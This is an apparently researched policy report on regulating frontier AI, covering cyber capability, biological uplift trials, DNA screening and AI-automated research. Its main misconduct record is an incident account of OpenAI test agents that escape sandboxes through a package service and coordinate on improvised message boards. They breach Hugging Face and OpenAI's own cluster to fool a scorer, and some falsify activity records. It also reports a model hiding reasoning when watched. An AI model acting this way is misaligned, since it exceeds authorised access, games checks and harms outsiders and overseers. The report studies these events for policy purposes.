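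OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical label, but the label changed the conditions of release. The company planned a broadly available version with safeguards and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might then have to review the flagged action, while a task sent by another company's software would stop.

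OpenAI alone wrote the definition, judged that Astra met it, and judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as internal, so OpenAI can rewrite it. AISI tested Astra before its release, but for a different danger, whether the model would take unauthorised actions (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI had no legal power to prevent the release.

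A developer that grades its own model has a reason to be lenient, since a higher level brings delay and cost. It may also have a reason to exaggerate, because a frightening capability is good publicity. OpenAI chose the more burdensome grade for Astra, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the behaviour AISI observed supports that assessment. So self-grading appears to have worked for Astra's capability. However, AISI turned off the safeguards for its test, so the test did not show whether they were good enough. The decision that they were good enough was more consequential than the capability grade, and the public has mainly OpenAI's word for it.

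### Damage and repair since April

There is much less evidence of real damage than of capability in tests. The clearest case is an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the attack as "AI-enabled". The harm was an externality because it fell on the people who lost access. But "AI-enabled" could mean that a model planned and ran the whole attack or only that it wrote a convincing email. Without knowing which model the attackers used, and for what, nobody can say whether a rule on frontier developers would have made a difference.

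The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These national figures do not show how much AI contributed, because they include attacks with and without it. The period also ended the day before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

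Official warnings so far are mostly about future threats. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. CBS News reports that the US National Security Agency sees discoveries by frontier AI companies, combined with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. Neither the Department for Work and Pensions attack nor Zero Energy comes close to meeting the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, although an attack on a power grid might.

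Defenders also benefit, though by how much is hard to quantify. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in the spring, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. If a defender finds a flaw first and someone repairs it, attackers cannot use it. A software company can run a model on its code before selling it, which an outsider cannot do, and can develop one fix for all its customers. But each customer then has to install the fix. Haigh now advises organisations to do so within hours rather than days, and some old industrial systems cannot take updates at all.

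Whether attackers or defenders benefit more therefore depends less on the model than on who owns the target. A large bank with a security team may have the advantage, because it can test its network as easily as a criminal can and act on the results the same day. A small hospital with an outdated records system gains little from learning about more flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that fuzzers helped defenders in the end, but fuzzers only found flaws. The Astra models also found ways to exploit them, which leaves defenders less time to respond before a newly discovered flaw is used in an attack.

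### What a rule could target

Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in Britain and the United States, whatever tool the intruder used and wherever its developer is based. But intruders are hard to catch. ITPro reports that the NCSC expects Russia, China or other hostile states to be behind many of the attacks on infrastructure, and their hackers have little reason to fear a British court. The FBI has started an operation named Countershift against AI cyberattacks, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Prosecution punishes some attackers and deters others, but it can do little about an attack that costs $168 and comes from a country that will not extradite the attacker.

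Testing before release is the option that AISI's work supports best. It is cheap for the developer, at a few hundred dollars a run, and most of the expense is in building the range. Writing the duty into law is harder. A statute that named The Last Ones as its test in April would have been out of date by December, when AISI's next major range had also been solved. It would be better to define the relevant ability in law, such as breaking into a defended network without human help, and let a public body choose and replace the tests. That body would need to test the model with safeguards off to learn what it can do, and with safeguards on to learn what a customer can make it do. It would also have to set a realistic budget and repeat the test on later versions, since Mythos Preview seems to have improved between April and May without a change of name.

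Staged access means giving a powerful model to vetted defenders before everyone else, so that they can find and repair flaws first. OpenAI uses a form of staged access by separating the public version of Astra from the full version. A law could require a minimum head start, but officials or the company would have to decide who counts as a defender. Large security firms would qualify easily, while a school district might not know it could apply. The head start would be short. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. That is enough time to fix widely used software, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

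A rule requiring developers to secure model weights, the trained parameters, would protect the other safeguards. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without monitoring and try to remove its built-in refusals. AISI's tests with the safeguards off show roughly what capabilities such a thief would have. The rule would have almost no effect on ordinary users, because it does not restrict what they can ask of a model. Like a licence, it would have to apply before release, since the weights could be stolen before then. It would not address models whose developers publish the weights.

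None of these rules would make the target harder to attack. Governments could instead require whoever runs a hospital, power grid or benefits system to take precautions such as installing updates quickly and keeping tested backups. ITPro quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who blames the gaps that AI has exposed on "years of technical debt" and a failure to apply basic protections. Haigh says that the necessary tools and standards already exist, and that only the urgency is new. Such requirements would work against every attacker, including one who uses a foreign model or no model. They would also be expensive for the organisations least able to pay. Replacing the oldest systems would take years, whereas AISI's hardest test went from unsolved to cheap to solve within months.

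## Biological weapons and the trial that found no clear uplift

AISI can measure cyber capability by letting a model attack a simulated network. The equivalent test for biological weapons would mean asking people to build one, so researchers instead measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the internet alone. If 10 of 100 people complete a task with the internet, and 20 of 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is twofold. The internet is the right baseline for regulation because a rule on models can remove only the help that models add to what people can already find in textbooks and online videos.

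### Tests on paper

Models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, even though the questions were in the experts' own specialties. The experts averaged 22 percent on those questions, while the latest models have scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Biology novices who used models scored 28 percent, which beat the experts but was about half of what the latest models scored alone. Some of that gap may be due to the novices using older models, but a novice also has to ask the right question and notice when the answer is wrong.

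Studies of people working on paper or at a computer, with no laboratory work, have found conflicting evidence of uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 participants gained at most a slight, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise in which models made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

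### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a list of goals, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain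 the result.

The researchers' preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the model group completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut completion by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

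The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require roughly 300 people in each group.

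Most of the other measures leaned towards the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. To make use of all this information, the researchers later combined the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (That this interval and the one for the main measure both end at 2.62 is a coincidence.)

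If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies within the credible interval. That interval includes a reduction in success of about a quarter, no effect, and a doubling. Under the same assumptions, a fivefold or tenfold uplift is very unlikely for these novices with these models. The probability of some benefit is 85.5 percent, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

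Even a modest uplift on each task could compound over a long project. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, notes that someone with a 50 percent chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. She argues that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. But if an AI model raised the chance at every step to 70 percent, the overall odds would rise about tenfold, to 8 percent. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. The same statistical model estimated the uplift for the whole core sequence at 1.32, with a similarly wide interval.

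### Newer models and more skilled people

The participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Whether newer models would help more depends on why these helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to watch someone perform the techniques. But SecureBio and RAND, who analysed the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A better model can correct the advice, but participants would still need the manual skill to carry it out.

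Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist is more likely to spot a bad answer and may get more from a good one. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The trial did not test people like them. On the other hand, its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even the nine who completed the core tasks were still far from able to make a weapon.

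Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models released in 2026. The closest is a small exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with the help of either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither offered novices material uplift. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because there were only a few participants, one of them a significant outlier, and the plans were not tested in a laboratory. Comparing the two models also measures how much Beam adds to a risk that Kimi K3 already poses, not how much either model helps novices. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

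### The developers' ratings

In July 2025, while the trial's participants were still at work, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological risk, which it called a precaution. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because, as Hindustan Times reports, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the models had been shown to help, though the trial could not rule out such help either.

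Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Throughout 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it called the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

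Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold shortly before the June decision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems to fit the old wording better than the new.

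CB-2 decisions depend heavily on experts, since nobody can safely test whether a new weapon works. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on demanding scientific problems with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results. On a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

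Experts can recognise a plan that reads well but would fail, which a multiple-choice test can't do. They can also judge work that would be reckless to carry out. But they can't say how often a real attempt would succeed, and participants' impressions are a poor guide to uplift. In the 2025 trial, participants without models became more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it did.

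thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have crossed the line. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR drew attention to Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations, which are hard for anyone else to repeat. A law that used CB-2 as its trigger would therefore leave a good deal to whoever ran the assessment.

### Acting before the evidence is in

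Those who want rules now argue that the possible loss is too large to wait for proof. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei, who worries that many people are malicious but of average ability, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in 1,000 each year, and that AI doubles it. AI would then add an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die. A long record without attacks is therefore not very reassuring, and proof of the danger might come only with a catastrophe.

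Critics reply that this reasoning can justify any rule. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs the rule's drawbacks, and nobody can prove that the probability is zero. The same reasoning could justify a ban on virology textbooks. It could also justify opposing a rule, because a restriction that slowed vaccine research could lead to millions of deaths in the next pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a grounded probability to put into the calculation. Transformer adds that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise.

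The critics are right that the size of the potential loss does not justify regulation by itself. Supporters also need some evidence that AI appreciably raises the probability of that loss, and that the proposed rule would lower it at a reasonable cost. There is a little evidence on the first point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial makes an uplift that large improbable for the models and novices it tested, but models have since improved. This evidence seems enough to justify requiring developers to test their models, protect their weights, and pay for a larger trial that includes trained biologists. It is weak support for a power to forbid a model's release on biological grounds alone.

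### Screening DNA orders

A government can also act later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who heads a supplier that already does this voluntarily, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the law should require it, because screening costs money and a competitor that skips it may win the order.

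US federal policy requires DNA screening only for research with federal funding. A 2024 framework set this condition for life-sciences research, and the White House replaced it with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block unauthorised jobs. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

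The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a terrorist is unlikely to have federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further gaps that US specialists have identified. Kevin Esvelt of MIT regards the exemption for short sequences as a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover machines already in use or ways of altering pathogens that need no synthetic DNA. NIST, which has to make the system work, may not get enough money to do so. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would provide a basis for closing the largest gap, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier.

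FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening. Their support costs them little because the duties would fall on another industry. Leaders of US DNA manufacturers signed too, even though their companies would bear the cost. Those companies also stand to gain if the law binds cheaper rivals, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy.

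Narayanan and Kapoor note that screening works whether or not an attacker uses AI, so it is worthwhile even if the uplift is zero. That is a great advantage over rules on models when the evidence of uplift is this uncertain. Screening also interferes less with legitimate work than model filters do. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's filters stopped so many harmless biology requests that Anthropic cut blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring fields such as virology. A developer can also leave its filters off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

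Rules on models can still cover risks that screening cannot, such as help with planning or with weapons that require no DNA order. AI may also weaken screening itself. Gammack warns that a model could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on a test of evading screening. Developers could run that test before release and give the results to those who maintain the screening software, which would improve screening without restricting access to the model.

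## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the hacking. With cyberattacks and biological weapons, the main danger is that a person might use a model to do harm, but nobody had asked these models to break in.

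### From a training run in May to the breach in July

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they escaped through it.

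In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. As more agents found such notes and added their own, the service became a message board. By 26 May agents were using the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

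On 26 June agents took administrator control of the package service. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as a record of warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

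By 8 July agents had regained internet access and had a new message board. Two days later one of them found working login credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had exposed online. On 11 July agents used unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator control of several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected passwords for databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

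Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and shut the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify whose model was behind it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

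Meanwhile, agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, unusual activity involving the package service's credentials set off an alert, and a few hours later agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible, eight days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. One of its teams had first seen agents online without permission about eight weeks before the announcement.

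### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

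OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as cheating, an attempt to find the answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, learning about the scorer was the main motive of about 60 percent, while about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

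Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet more than 90 percent of the agents already established on the board took part. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made small falsifications in their own activity records as experiments in deceiving the scorer. The investigators found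 little sign that agents were trying to deceive people.

The numbers are more reliable than the account of the models' motives, which depends on interpreting what they wrote as they worked. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, although they say the report notes any important removals. They acknowledge that they were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

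### Other breaches in 2026

Models from developers other than OpenAI also broke into real systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. The Australian government learned only in September that a Medicare portal had been accessed in June. Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents as well as OpenAI's.

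### Harm from a model that nobody could buy

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and put its staff to work around the clock, which makes the harm an externality. The agents also took over part of OpenAI's own network, and the company locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs, so it already had good reason to be careful. On 27 June its staff seem to have misjudged what they were looking at. A larger fine would not necessarily have corrected that mistake, but a rule requiring them to stop the test until they understood what was happening might have.

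A law whose duties begin at public release would not have covered the research model. A law on internal deployment could also exclude the model if it defined deployment only as employees using a model in their daily work. The first warnings came from training runs and the attack came from a capability test, so the law would have to cover training and testing explicitly. A compute threshold could have covered the model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, if the duties applied from training onwards.

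A trigger based on the developer's plans for release would be less reliable. In July, OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had never intended to release the model. Both descriptions may be honest, since a prototype can be an early step towards a product, but a company's legal duties should not depend on which one it chooses.

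Models may also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it, because developers design many safeguards for the finished product. According to OpenAI's preliminary figures from experiments after the incident, the software and standing instructions it uses for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a capability test has to run with the filters off, as AISI's did. A law that makes such tests compulsory will create more opportunities for this kind of accident, so it also needs to regulate the conditions in which the tests are run.

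Hugging Face detected the July breach itself but needed OpenAI to explain why it happened and identify the models involved. It might have traced the attack on its own, since its evidence included the address of OpenAI's package service. Outsiders depended more on OpenAI to learn what had happened earlier. OpenAI's August report described an episode on 26 May in which agents used exposed credentials to create a repository and a small program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI considers that episode unconnected with the July breach.

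The incident also bears on loss of control, the risk that Narayanan and Kapoor had called speculative. Agents have now exceeded their developer's authority and harmed outsiders, though this falls far short of a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a high test score, most of their activity faded once a large group of runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI could shut the model down. But ending a run did not always remove the danger, because on 19 July a different internal model, in a separate test, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

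### An ordinary security failure?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a less alarmed view. It attributes the attack's success to exposed credentials and poorly isolated code, and says that security engineers have recommended the remedies for years. It finds only the attacker's speed and autonomy new. Much of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the package service. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left a program open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a staging post. Modal's technology chief said that the company's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

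The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

Besides exploiting weak security, the agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in the package software, which JFrog makes. They also escaped again just after OpenAI had repaired its package service. If basic security would have prevented the breach, that is a reason to require it of a company whose machines run thousands of agents skilled at hacking, as we require it of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. It is a poor argument for a power to block model releases, because this model was not going to be released.

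Sceptics can also point out that the law already forbids unauthorised access to computers. But US criminal law punishes people who do it intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because Hugging Face knows whom to sue and can add up its costs, and OpenAI had weeks of warnings. Senator Hawley's preference for lawsuits makes sense in a case like this, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and Hugging Face had the advantage that OpenAI published the evidence.

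When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The attacking agents were running without those safeguards. Rules that tightened the safeguards on public models or restricted open-weight ones could therefore have hindered Hugging Face's investigation without restraining the attacker.

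### Duties that might have prevented the breach

A duty to improve security in the test environment is the one most likely to have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet and added independent barriers, so that one broken control should not expose outsiders. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim somewhat overstates how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI revised the system after learning what to look for.

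A statute could not usefully list such measures, since the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. It could require several independent barriers, regular attempts by outsiders to break them, and a stopping rule. OpenAI has adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face if OpenAI had applied it on 27 June, or on 5 July until somebody understood the message board. Pausing would have delayed an experiment, which is minor compared with the harm to Hugging Face.

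AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some members of Congress want AI companies to have a "kill switch" to use in a breach. Whether or not the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a model under test, a switch helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's staff considered stopping the run in June but saw no need to.

Extending the law to training, testing and other internal use would have made the other duties apply in time, though it would not have prevented anything by itself. Amodei's November proposal for risk assessments already covers these activities. But a large developer trains and tests many experimental versions, and fully assessing each one would make it hard to pick out the important ones. The duty to assess could instead apply when a model above the compute threshold has strong cyber skills and access to tools while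 its safeguards are off. Anyone assessing ExploitGym under that rule should have considered what a persistent agent would do with an impossible task, but might not have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise.

### Duties that would mainly have disclosed it

Mandatory incident reporting is among the leading proposals in Congress, according to AP. A reporting deadline would have changed little about the July disclosure, since OpenAI went public two days after the alert that led it to find out what had happened. A deadline would matter more in a case like the Medicare portal, where about three months passed before disclosure, but only if the developer had known about the breach in June, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't apply until the developer notices the breach.

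A law requiring companies to report near misses might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in a cyber test had seized control of an internal service. No outsider had yet suffered serious harm, so a law that defines an incident by the damage done would not have required a report. A broader definition would have informed an official six days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the report would only have improved the record unless the official had enough expertise to recognise its importance and the power to ask for a pause.

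Giving independent investigators access after an incident can prevent the next one. Wijk and colleagues corrected the public understanding of why the agents attacked, which affects the remedy. If agents attack to find answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but if they attack to understand a scorer they have misread, the developer also has to change how it sets and explains the tests. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the team back when its data proved incomplete, which is more than any law is known to have compelled.

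The investigators still had no permission to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or whether the planned repairs would succeed. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to examine the root causes and the repairs, and says this could take weeks or months. A company can currently restrict what investigators examine or refuse to invite any. A legal right of access after a serious incident would remove that choice. It would also address the investigators' worry about candour, because they would no longer risk losing the next invitation by writing a critical report.

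## AI systems that do AI research

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI use models that are not yet available to the public to build better ones. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but could become "capable of it in the near future". He wants Congress to slow the process.

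### Why faster research is a risk in itself

Breaking into networks and designing pathogens are particular skills, whereas AI research can improve a model at almost anything. If AI doubles the speed of research, every later advance arrives in half the time, and people have half as long to prepare for it. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range. At double speed, models would make ten months' worth of progress in that time. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives the same reason for measuring the pace of research, writing that it determines how quickly the risks grow.

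The other worry is that people will understand new models less well. Someone who designs a training method usually has some idea of why it works. If models choose the methods, write the code and check the results, the developer's staff may know little about a new model beyond its test scores. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warning that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, but did not ask it to slow that research yet.

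Developers already have trouble understanding their models. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can detect the test. A company that trains successor models faster has less time to solve such problems, although it may also have better AI tools for solving them.

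Slowing down also has drawbacks. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, point out that advances in AI could bring new cures and other large benefits. They nevertheless recommend preparing now, through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. How urgent the matter seems depends partly on what happens outside the AI companies. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon are unworried because they expect it to change the physical world slowly. That is a reasonable comfort about dangers that require factories or laboratories, but computer intrusions don't require them.

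### Task length and the share of research that Claude leads

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do on its own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, though AISI's version for cyber tasks uses 80 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and it may fail at a shorter task that is less clearly defined.

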